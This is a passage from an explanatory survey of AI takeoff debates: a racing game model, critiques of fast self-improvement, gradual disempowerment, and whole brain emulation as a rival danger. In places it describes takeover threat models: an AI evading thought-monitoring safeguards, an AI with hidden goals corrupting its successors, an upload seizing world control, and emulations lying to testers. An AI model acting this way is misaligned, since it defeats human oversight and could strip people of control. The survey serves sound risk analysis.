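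Better computer security might help a lot at the first level but would be nearly irrelevant at the third. Conitzer finds hints of the third level in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story, where safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts fail because the AI comes to think in a language whose content differs from that of human thought. He notes that Favaro and Clark, by contrast, expect ordinary bottlenecks to keep setting the pace of most people's lives. He knows of no good argument about which level to expect.

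Conitzer's game leaves the outcome open and represents the danger as one number. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1, and the other gains nothing from it. Each project also does expected damage *r* to both players. He first assumes that the damage from two projects adds up, and then that it overlaps completely, as it would if self-improvement either always destroys humanity or never does. The game is symmetrical, so only one player's payoffs need to be shown.

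| | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* | −*r* | 0 |
| with *r* = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| with *r* = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| with *r* = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Damage overlaps completely | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* | −*r* | 0 |
| with *r* = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does. At *r* = 1/4, both players start and both are better off. At *r* = 3/4, each player still gains by starting, but when both start, each ends up at −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's best choice leaves both worse off, and it arises whenever *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 3/2, neither player would start, because a project would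 hurt its own creator more than it helped.

Complete overlap changes the last of these cases. If the rival has not started, a player with *r* = 3/2 still does best to hold back, getting 0 rather than −1/2. But if the rival has started, the damage will happen anyway, so the player does better to start too, getting −1/2 rather than −3/2. It is therefore stable for both players to hold back and also for both to start, even though neither would start alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

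Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, lighting even one will burn it all down. Someone living there alone would never take that risk, but someone whose neighbour is already lighting candles gains nothing by not lighting their own. Conitzer thinks the neighbours could end up in this situation if they had always lit tiny candles safely and then the shops started selling only huge ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead, and may keep expecting it after the danger has grown.

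He suspects that the harms from two projects partly overlap, and the trap can persist when they do. If a second project did half as much damage as the first, a player with *r* = 3/2 whose rival had started would gain 1 by joining in and add only 3/4 to its own losses.

Whether an agreement needs enforcement depends on which game the players are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each has a reason to break any agreement, so somebody has to enforce it. In a Stag Hunt, neither wants to start first, and a credible assurance that the other will hold back may be enough. Conitzer believes the players should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

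That is harder if they disagree about the danger. Suppose the damage overlaps completely, and one company believes *r* is 1/4 while the other believes it is 3/2. The first will start whatever the second does. The second, seeing this, will start too, although it expects to lose by it. Two companies could easily disagree this much, since expert estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The possibility of a decisive strategic advantage adds to the pressure to start. Conitzer's players cannot stop each other from succeeding, but a real company might think that starting first is the only way to keep a rival from controlling the world.

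## The view that self-improvement will be slow or limited

The fear that a rival could control the world by starting first makes sense only if takeoff is sudden. For that to happen, intelligence must be a general ability that better software can raise, and improvements must keep coming without getting much harder to find. One project must also be able to make most of those improvements by itself, and the resulting intelligence must quickly translate into power over the outside world. Critics of sudden takeoff usually deny only one or two of these premises and accept much of the rest.

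### Hanson on thousands of small insights

In the 2008 debate, Robin Hanson analyzed seed AI as an economist, asking how tools improve other tools. Sometimes tool A helps people improve B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. If the circle is short and the help is strong, all three can improve very quickly for a while. As Hanson and Yudkowsky record, Hanson thought such bursts usually run out. He said that no more than three in history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

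Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools in secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

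Hanson therefore denies that one project could make most of the improvements by itself. He accepts that growth could speed up enormously, and expected brain emulation to cause this, but he expects the gains to spread across the economy. He wrote that the best competitor's lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and smaller if competitors buy from each other, share standards or can copy each other's work. One form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced less lopsided results. Hanson's main explanation is that information had come to spread much more easily between competitors.

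Yudkowsky accepted the list but added what he considered a more important condition, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. This resembles his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, in which a better computer mouse is the weak kind because it leaves its designer's brain unchanged. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in teams of people with tools.

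AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected, through many small improvements that rivals soon copy. But his argument gets weaker once AI can do research, because a company with enough computers could run thousands of copies of the same AI. Those copies could form the community that Hanson thought necessary, and their insights would be less likely to leak because they would all work inside one company.

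### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence is not a general ability that better software alone can raise. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days on the ocean floor, and said that children who grow up in the wild never learn to speak. He compared improving a brain without changing its surroundings to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and leaving everything else the same. He also argued that people's ability to design AI resides mostly in books, computers and institutions, so a single AI could not design a better one by itself, any more than a single person could.

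Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Aaronson, a computer scientist, considered the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see it in an argument about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky explained what was wrong with using it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Suppose a coin has landed heads M times and tails N times, and that its bias could originally have been anything. A rule that goes back to Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss:

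(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the probability is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule soon adapts to a coin with any bias. It would be useless if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, because even a thousand heads in a row would then reveal nothing about the next toss. The theorem gives all sequences equal weight. In the real world, the past is a guide to the future, so some methods work on a far wider range of problems than others.

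Chollet has better arguments from experience. He argued that exceptionally clever people do not take over the world, and that science has not accelerated much despite having far more scientists and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy for the lack of acceleration. He also pointed out that people all have nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences between them reveal little about what other designs could do. Similarly, even the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show what a human brain can do. His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games and far surpassed human players within three days.

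AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the claim that no single system can get beyond what a civilization has built up. But it could play millions of games against itself quickly because the rules of Go fit in a small program. Nobody has an equally good simulator for chemistry or for the training of large AIs, so researchers in those fields have to run experiments and wait for the results. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this delay. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still fit a year of progress into about a week.

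### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to exceed ours by several orders of magnitude, as the hypothesis claims. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it does so in less than 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need unusually strong evidence because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

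Thorstad expects AI progress to slow mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. AIs doing research might be better than people at keeping track of what is already known, but he argues that they would still run out of easy discoveries.

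Bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build chip factories, would slow progress too. If a process has ten steps of equal length and nine of them become a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only about nine times faster. Even if those nine steps became instantaneous, the process would be only ten times faster.

Thorstad also finds the evidence for sustained growth weak. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Bostrom's model assumes that computers had been improving under roughly constant effort, but the research effort needed to double chip capacity grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

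Diminishing returns would not necessarily prevent a takeoff. In a software-only singularity, if each doubling in efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. Even if a bottleneck limited the speed-up to tenfold, a decade of progress would take only a year. An AI might also become dangerous long before it was a thousand times as intelligent as a person, though it is unclear what that comparison would mean.

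It isn't clear how to measure growth in intelligence, and this causes trouble for both sides. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, suggests that designing machines might have similar diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence at time T would grow like T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. But Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess ratings are themselves logarithmic. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, neither Bostrom's thousandfold increase nor CITP's near-linear growth has a definite meaning.

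Ord identifies another limit, set by how long each round of improvement takes. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation reached infinite speed after four years because each round took half as long as the one before. Ord proves that separate rounds can produce such a result only if the time per round shrinks quickly towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. But growth can be extremely fast without becoming infinite. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1, each round takes six months, and each round adds the square of the current level. Its ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after two and a half years. Nobody has shown that AI would improve at anything like this rate, but a minimum time per round does not rule it out.

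### Hall on improvement without limit

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether a program could reach a level of ability from which it could improve itself without limit. Being able to build an equally capable AI would not be enough, because people might build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another, without any of them building a better one.

There are several reasons to doubt that such a level exists. Chimpanzees will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, and people may likewise be unable to build one as clever as a person. Earlier self-improving programs, including Eurisko, had all stalled. Without assumptions about what it is likely to find, a learner will learn too slowly to be useful, but those assumptions also limit what it can learn.

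Hall nevertheless concluded that unlimited improvement is possible. Evolution should have stalled at single-celled life by the reasoning that explains Eurisko's failure, but it didn't. He was most impressed by the scientific community, which seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn. Individual scientists die, and some cling to bad assumptions, but new scientists bring different ones. Anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as a person could build a community of such machines.

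Hall therefore objects only to the claim that a takeoff would be sudden. He argues that one AI of ordinary human ability could not start a takeoff, because that would take a community of AIs as able as research scientists. He expected this to happen slowly, partly because, by his estimate, only the world's top ten or so supercomputers in 2007 could have run even one human-level AI. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which now looks wrong, since AI systems became useful programmers while driverless trucks were still rare.

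Once an AI is as good as a research scientist, its owner can copy it for the cost of the computers. But Hall's argument suggests a better reason to expect slow self-improvement. A scientific community succeeds partly because its members make different assumptions. Copies of one AI would presumably all make the same ones, so even a thousand copies might get stuck at the same point.

### Limits from physics and computer science

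Yampolskiy, though a pessimist about AI, collected many arguments that self-improvement has limits. Some concern ordinary programs, such as one that speeds up other programs and can also speed up its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster the second, but it would stop improving after a few more rounds. A seed AI is supposed to escape this limit by inventing completely new methods, so Yampolskiy also considered limits that would apply to any program.

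| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits on computing speed, memory and energy use | Growth that never ends | Machines far more capable than people |
| Games with a known perfect strategy, such as draughts | Getting better at a game after mastering that strategy | Getting better at other things |
| Problems that no program can solve, or that take impossibly long to solve exactly | An AI that can solve every problem | Good approximate answers, and better answers than people can find |
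| Rice's theorem | One test that can tell whether any program whatsoever is intelligent | Tests for programs that an AI has designed to be testable |
| Löb's theorem | A consistent system of mathematics, rich enough for arithmetic, that can prove its own proofs reliable | Improvement by trial and error |
| The memory needed for a complete model of oneself | An AI that simulates all of itself and has memory left over | Changing one part at a time, or training a successor without fully understanding it |

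A result by Matt Mahoney sounds more damaging. It concerns a program that writes a better version of itself, which then does the same, and so on, with no information coming in from outside. Running this process for *n* rounds produces the *n*th version, so the first program and the number *n* completely describe that version. Writing down the number one million takes only about 20 bits, so the millionth version contains hardly any information that the first did not.

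But a program can become much better at using the information it has. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, a learning method and some random numbers, and it far surpassed human players. A seed AI could also get new information by reading books and running experiments, which Mahoney's result does not cover.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He argues that if a program rewrites itself and then solves a problem it supposedly could not solve, it was able to solve the problem all along, because the rewriting was part of the solution. This works only if a program can already do everything it will ever manage to do, which would also mean that a newborn who will grow up to be a mathematician can already do calculus.

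Some of these limits may make self-improvement more dangerous without making it much slower. Löb's theorem makes it hard for an AI to prove that a successor with the same axioms will reason correctly. The AI could use trial and error instead, but then it would have no guarantee that the successor keeps the same goals. Yampolskiy worries that small bugs could also accumulate from one version to the next until they distort the system's judgement of its own successors.

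### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start with what happens after an invention. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry, partly because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. In a passage quoted on the Berkman Klein Center's website (2025), they complain that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as a separate species.

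In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new capability, such as a language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. During diffusion, a few people use the product to make simple apps, and much later people may come to expect software tailored to each of them. A sudden advance in invention would not necessarily speed up the other two stages. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI policy, summarizes it as concluding that the effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

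Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a jump in AI's abilities would quickly give it power over the world. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", according to an outline of their essay reproduced on Stephens's page *AI as Normal Technology*.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect AI to change hospitals and schools gradually, but a weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff. As soon as a new system is ready, an AI company can use it to help design the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case about what would happen after a takeoff, because a superintelligence would initially control few robots or factories. But a hostile one would not have to wait for customers to adopt it if it could break into their computers.

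### Whether slow means safe

A gradual takeoff could still end in disaster. Each critic's objection, even if it is correct, leaves some way for people to lose control.

| Critic | What the critic denies | How people could still lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | One project can make most of the improvements by itself | Many AIs with different owners displace people together |
| Chollet | Better software alone can greatly raise intelligence | AIs improve along with their surroundings, and come to run more and more of civilization |
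| Thorstad | Growth stays fast through many rounds of improvement | Growth levels off only after AI is too capable for people to control |
| Hall | One AI of ordinary human ability can start a takeoff | A community of AI scientists starts one later |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Greater ability quickly becomes power over the world | People hand over that power themselves, over decades |

Thorstad accepts that some arguments for existential risk do not depend on a sudden takeoff, but says they need more support. A slow takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely, and a less capable AI might be unable to cause an existential catastrophe even if it tried. Thorstad notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. These are good objections to scenarios in which an AI seizes control, but they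 are weaker against scenarios in which people hand control over.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could gradually lose power to AI. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to look after people. A company that keeps people in charge may also lose business to one that doesn't. None of this requires an AI to plot against anyone, and each step may seem sensible to the people taking it.

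A slow takeoff gives people time to correct mistakes, but they also have to notice the mistakes and be able to undo them. An electricity company that lets AI run its grid for ten years may get plenty of warning that something is wrong but no longer employ anyone who knows how to run the grid without AI.

Hidden goals could also survive a slow takeoff. Ord warns that a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors if it helped to design them. More time would give researchers more chances to discover this, but self-improvement may advance AI's abilities faster than it advances safety research. Thorstad suggests that a distant danger may be better left to later generations, who will be richer and know more, but they could fix the systems only if they still controlled them.

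## The view that whole brain emulation is a comparable danger

Hanson expected brain emulation, not self-improving software, to cause the next great jump in economic growth. Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The builders would not need to know how to design a mind, because they would be copying one that already works. But the copy would be software, which some writers think would make it about as dangerous as a seed AI.

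### Scanning, translation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the best-known technical account of the method, grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It divides the work into three steps, beginning with scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice, probably with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, so the workshop's participants thought each point in the image should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Slicing destroys the brain, but scanning a living one in this detail looks much harder.

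The next step, translation, turns the images into a model. Software has to correct distortions, follow each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses where neurons connect, and estimate how each synapse behaves. Electron microscopes show shapes much better than chemistry, so researchers would have to infer what a synapse does from how it looks, or find another way to measure it. In the last step, simulation, a computer calculates how each part of the model affects the others, thousands of times per simulated second. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but these would take a small fraction of the computing power.

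People can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, just as they can copy a page in a language they can't read. But they need to know how much detail they can leave out. A program that emulates an old computer can ignore the electric currents in the computer's circuits, because only the ones and zeros affect the result. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A turbulent fluid lacks it, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If brains lack it too, whole brain emulation won't work.

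Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the workshop's participants expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. The table gives the roadmap's estimates for one human brain. The years are optimistic and cautious estimates of when enough processing power would cost $1 million.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
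|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Neurons, their connections and when each one fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also the currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

A project with $1 billion was estimated to be able to afford level 5 emulation in 2022 on optimistic assumptions, or in 2049 on less optimistic ones. These dates are only for the computers, and the optimistic ones were too early. Frontier, the first supercomputer officially confirmed to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

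On the other hand, emulation may need less computing power than the roadmap assumed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post written with an AI's help, estimates that a model roughly as detailed as level 5 would need only 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, partly because a program can skip idle synapses. Memory would then be the main constraint, and one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI.

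### How an emulation could act as a seed AI

Barrett and Baum count emulation as a possible seed AI because an emulated AI researcher could presumably design AIs, as people can. An emulation could also move to faster chips or use more of them, which a biological brain can't readily do.

An emulation would find it harder to redesign itself. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, which is so tangled that it is hard to change one part without disturbing others. Reading its own code would help an emulation as little as it helps a trained neural network.

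An emulation could still improve by trial and error. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them and using the best as the starting point for the next round. Experimenters could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the experimenters would delete those copies and try again. Small edits to a brain might eventually stop producing gains, as Eurisko's edits to itself did. But an emulation that could no longer improve itself might still design another kind of AI that could.

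Copying and speed would matter a great deal even without editing. Suppose a laboratory emulates one good AI researcher and runs 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed. In one calendar year, each copy would experience 100 years, and together they would do 100,000 years of work. Running 100,000 copies at ordinary speed would produce the same total, but the copies would have only one year, rather than 100, to build on each other's discoveries.

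The fast copies would also spend much of their time waiting. A month-long experiment would seem to them to last more than eight years. They would share the original researcher's blind spots as well, unless the laboratory emulated several different people.

By the post's estimates, the example would also require between 450 million and 1.5 billion H100s for processing alone. The post uses a forecast that the world's AI computing will total the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. About half of that could run the same 1,000 copies at ordinary human speed. The first emulations would therefore be a small and very expensive group of researchers, and would become a large, fast one only if computers got much cheaper or the software much more efficient.

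### An upload that takes power

In 2002 Bostrom described what might happen if uploads, meaning emulated people, came before human-level AI. In his scenario, one upload begins to improve itself recursively, perhaps by streamlining its own architecture. If takeoff is fast, it becomes superintelligent while everyone else remains at roughly human level. It could then stop anyone else from uploading and arrange the world to suit itself.

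Bostrom called this a "shriek", his term for a future in which civilization survives but falls far short of its potential. Nobody has to die in a shriek, and the upload might even look after everyone, but people could no longer decide their own future. Bostrom listed the shrieks in approximate order of probability and put this one first, ahead of a superintelligence with faulty goals. AI has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, so fewer people would choose that order today.

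An upload that needed 10,000 expensive chips couldn't hide on a home computer, and the owner of the chips could switch it off. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing time. If computing time were easy to steal, emulation would be more likely to destabilize world politics. Secure computers would not help much, however, if the upload were a copy of their owner. A dictator or billionaire might pay for the whole project to become the first upload.

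### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman worries more about large numbers of ordinary emulations that cooperate almost perfectly than about one exceptional upload. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. An employer could make such sacrifices routine by saving an emulated worker in her most alert state, loading a fresh copy for each short job, and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

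Most people would presumably refuse to live like this, but an employer would need only one suitable person to agree, and could then make any number of copies. Some people might not regard deletion as death. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier risks death for a country, knowing that other copies would carry on.

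Superorganisms might be much more willing than people to start a devastating war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, although retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary human citizens of the attacking power would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members by building more computers, so it might accept those losses.

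A government could also staff its whole army and police force with copies of one loyal officer. It would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state after a short period of work, before the copy's opinions had time to change. There could be one such officer for every other resident. Dictators often fall when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, but copies of an officer who had passed a loyalty test would be less likely to refuse.

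The same methods might prevent some disasters. Rival governments could set up joint teams of inspectors to enforce a treaty, and regularly reset the inspectors so they could not carry home what they had learned. Shulman therefore thinks that superorganisms would make it easier for a single authority to control the world. This would increase the danger of permanent rule by someone with terrible values, but reduce the dangers of uncontrolled competition. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, describes the paper as another argument for the Singularity Institute's belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

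### Competition in Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson's most detailed account of a world without such an authority is his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He calls emulations "ems" and assumes that people can copy them and change their speed but can make only modest changes to their minds. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. The economy doubles every month or so. The whole era may last only a year or two, but it seems far longer to the ems, which typically run about a thousand times as fast as people.

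Hanson expects competition to make most ems poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an em lawyer earns $50 an hour and her computer costs $5 an hour to rent. Anyone who adds another copy makes $45 an hour, so people keep adding copies until legal fees fall, or computer rents rise, enough to close the gap. After that, an em lawyer earns only enough to rent her computer. Human lawyers would have to match her fees, which might not pay for food.

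Hanson expects most people to live on what they own instead. In an economy that doubles every month, people with savings could soon be rich, but the rest would depend on charity or the state. This works only if ems respect human property. Hanson thinks they would have good reason to, because the same laws would protect their own property, but ems would soon control those laws.

Hanson does not consider this future a catastrophe. He regards ems as people and expects most of them to find their lives worth living. His colleague Bryan Caplan argues that employers would choose extremely docile people to copy. Bostrom objects that competition might eventually remove people. His 2002 list of existential risks includes the gradual erosion of human values by evolutionary competition, which he considered significantly likely. In *Superintelligence* he compared an economy full of technical marvels,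 but with nobody conscious left to enjoy them, to a Disneyland without children.

This could happen if someone learned to separate job skills from the traits that normally accompany them, such as humour or affection. A worker without those traits might cost less to run. Suppose one em in a million accepts such an alteration, and altered ems then multiply 10 per cent a week faster than the rest. They would make up half the population in 145 weeks, or less than three years, even if nearly everyone else disapproved.

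A government could ban the alteration, but Shulman points out that a country without the ban might grow faster. When economies double every few weeks, even a small difference in growth could soon give one country an overwhelming military advantage. He also expects competition to force the adoption of changes that raise productivity but risk causing insanity or altering values.

Hanson's future stays recognizably human largely because he assumes minds are hard to alter. If trial and error on millions of copies worked as well as Shulman suggests, that assumption would soon fail. But if minds are hard to alter, emulations would also struggle to make themselves much more intelligent, which would make Bostrom's self-enhancing upload less likely.

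### Partial knowledge of the brain and neuromorphic AI

Emulation research could be dangerous even if it never produced an emulation, because it might lead to neuromorphic AI, which copies some principles of the brain without reproducing any particular person's brain. Barrett and Baum note that such an AI could think in human patterns but lack human motives, so giving it safe goals might be harder.

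*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that partial emulations will almost certainly come before complete ones, because some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others. A complete emulation must include the hardest parts, but an AI company needs only a few useful parts. For example, it might want the brain's method of learning so much from a few examples, but not whatever makes people love their children. The post concludes that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems in whole brain emulation would do harm.

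Shortcuts could have a similar effect. Researchers who can't measure how some part of the brain works may train an artificial network to do its job. The post describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves exactly like a human for 30 seconds but then slowly diverges, because its artificial learning method differs from the brain's. Its builders might consider it a success. It could also be very capable, because it's easier to find a learning method that works than to find the one the brain uses.

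*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that this danger is small at present. It calculates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, mainly because neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI. The first post similarly describes ordinary neuroscience as unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. However, it warns about a determined project that gets most of the way to an emulation, and a one-day estimate based on modest spending is little evidence about that risk.

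### Whether emulations would keep human values

Many people who fear seed AI would be less afraid of an emulation because it would start with human values. Nobody would have to explain happiness to an emulated person, who would already know that a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces is worthless. Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity, and even the Effective Altruism Forum post describes a true emulation as at least mostly safe in its aims. People also have long experience judging character, which would help them choose whom to emulate.

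Speed could also be an advantage. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leading country is four years ahead and has emulations that run 1,000 times as fast as people. The lead would give the emulations 4,000 subjective years to work on making AI safe. This assumes that the work is mostly thinking, and that the country uses the time for safety instead of extending its lead.

The first reason to doubt that an emulation would keep the values of the person scanned is that the copy might be inaccurate. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an emulation that shows the full range of normal human behaviour and one that reproduces a particular individual. A project might achieve only the first but believe it had achieved the second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes errors in emulating how synapses change over hours and days as especially likely. It compares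 the probable result to years of taking a psychiatric drug, which can leave someone recognizably the same person but with different emotions and habits. Such errors would be hard to catch in a short test.

Even a perfect copy would live very differently from the original. If an emulation ran at 100 times human speed, a person's ten-second pause would last nearly 17 minutes for it. It would probably talk mostly to other fast emulations, and in one calendar year it would live through a century. Nobody has lived this way, so nobody knows how a century of it would affect a person's loyalties.

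Power also changes people. Human rulers grow old, need allies and can be in only one place at a time, but an emulation might escape all three limits. A moderately selfish person who does little harm in an ordinary job could do a great deal of harm if ten thousand copies of that person controlled an army.

Editing an emulation would probably change its values most. Researchers can detect an improvement in mathematical ability much more easily than a slight loss of kindness, so selecting edits for ability might change an emulation's character without anyone noticing. Salamon herself warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

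Regular resets could keep an emulation's values the same, but they would erase everything it had learned since it was last saved. That loss is acceptable for an emulated police officer on a short shift, but not for an emulated scientist in the middle of a ten-year project. Shulman suggests saving a new copy after the emulation has learned something useful, but the copy would also keep any change in its values. Its managers would have to check each new version for such changes, much as the developers of a seed AI would.

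*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that the argument for emulations as a safer alternative to AI is weak, and that they are not obviously more trustworthy. That seems too harsh for an accurate, unedited emulation of a decent person, run at about human speed, which would be roughly as trustworthy as that person. But it would also be only about as capable, and the changes that would make it much more powerful would also make its values harder to predict.

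### Comparing the dangers

| | Seed AI of a new design | Whole brain emulation | Neuromorphic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | Whatever its programming or training produced, perhaps nothing like human values | Close to those of the person scanned, if the copy is accurate and nobody has edited it | Perhaps few human motives, even if it thinks in human ways |
| Predictability | Little experience to go on | Ordinary psychology is a good guide at first, but a poor one after much editing or a long time at high speed | Its resemblance to people could mislead those who judge it |
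| Speed | Might find better software that runs on existing computers | Gains at once from more and faster chips, but its tangled design is hard to improve | Can omit whatever makes a brain slow or hard to alter |
| Control | Might spread to many computers if it is efficient enough | Initially needs thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but may have a powerful owner and already understands people | Probably closer to a seed AI of a new design |

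An emulation would be easier to contain than an efficient seed AI while it needed a large data centre, but that protection would weaken as computers improved. Developers can save, reset and retest any software, so these methods give emulation no advantage over AI. An emulation's behaviour in tests would be easier to interpret, because people understand other people better than they understand AI. However, an emulated person could still lie, and would know from experience how people detect lies.

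The worst outcomes of the two routes are similar, since either could leave one mind or group in permanent control of the world, or replace people with something that has none of their values. A seed AI seems more likely to reach such an outcome quickly and by accident. With emulation, someone is more likely to have chosen the outcome, as a dictator might by uploading himself, or to have accepted it for fear of losing to competitors. Methods for giving an AI safe goals would do little to stop that dictator, because his emulation would have the goals he wanted.

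Emulation might also lead to a seed AI. Salamon does not consider emulation a stable state, because emulated researchers could design a more powerful AI faster than people can, and would probably do so unless somebody stopped AI research altogether. Even a well-run project staffed by copies of kind and careful people could therefore create a hostile AI.

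## The view that settling space would protect humanity from AI

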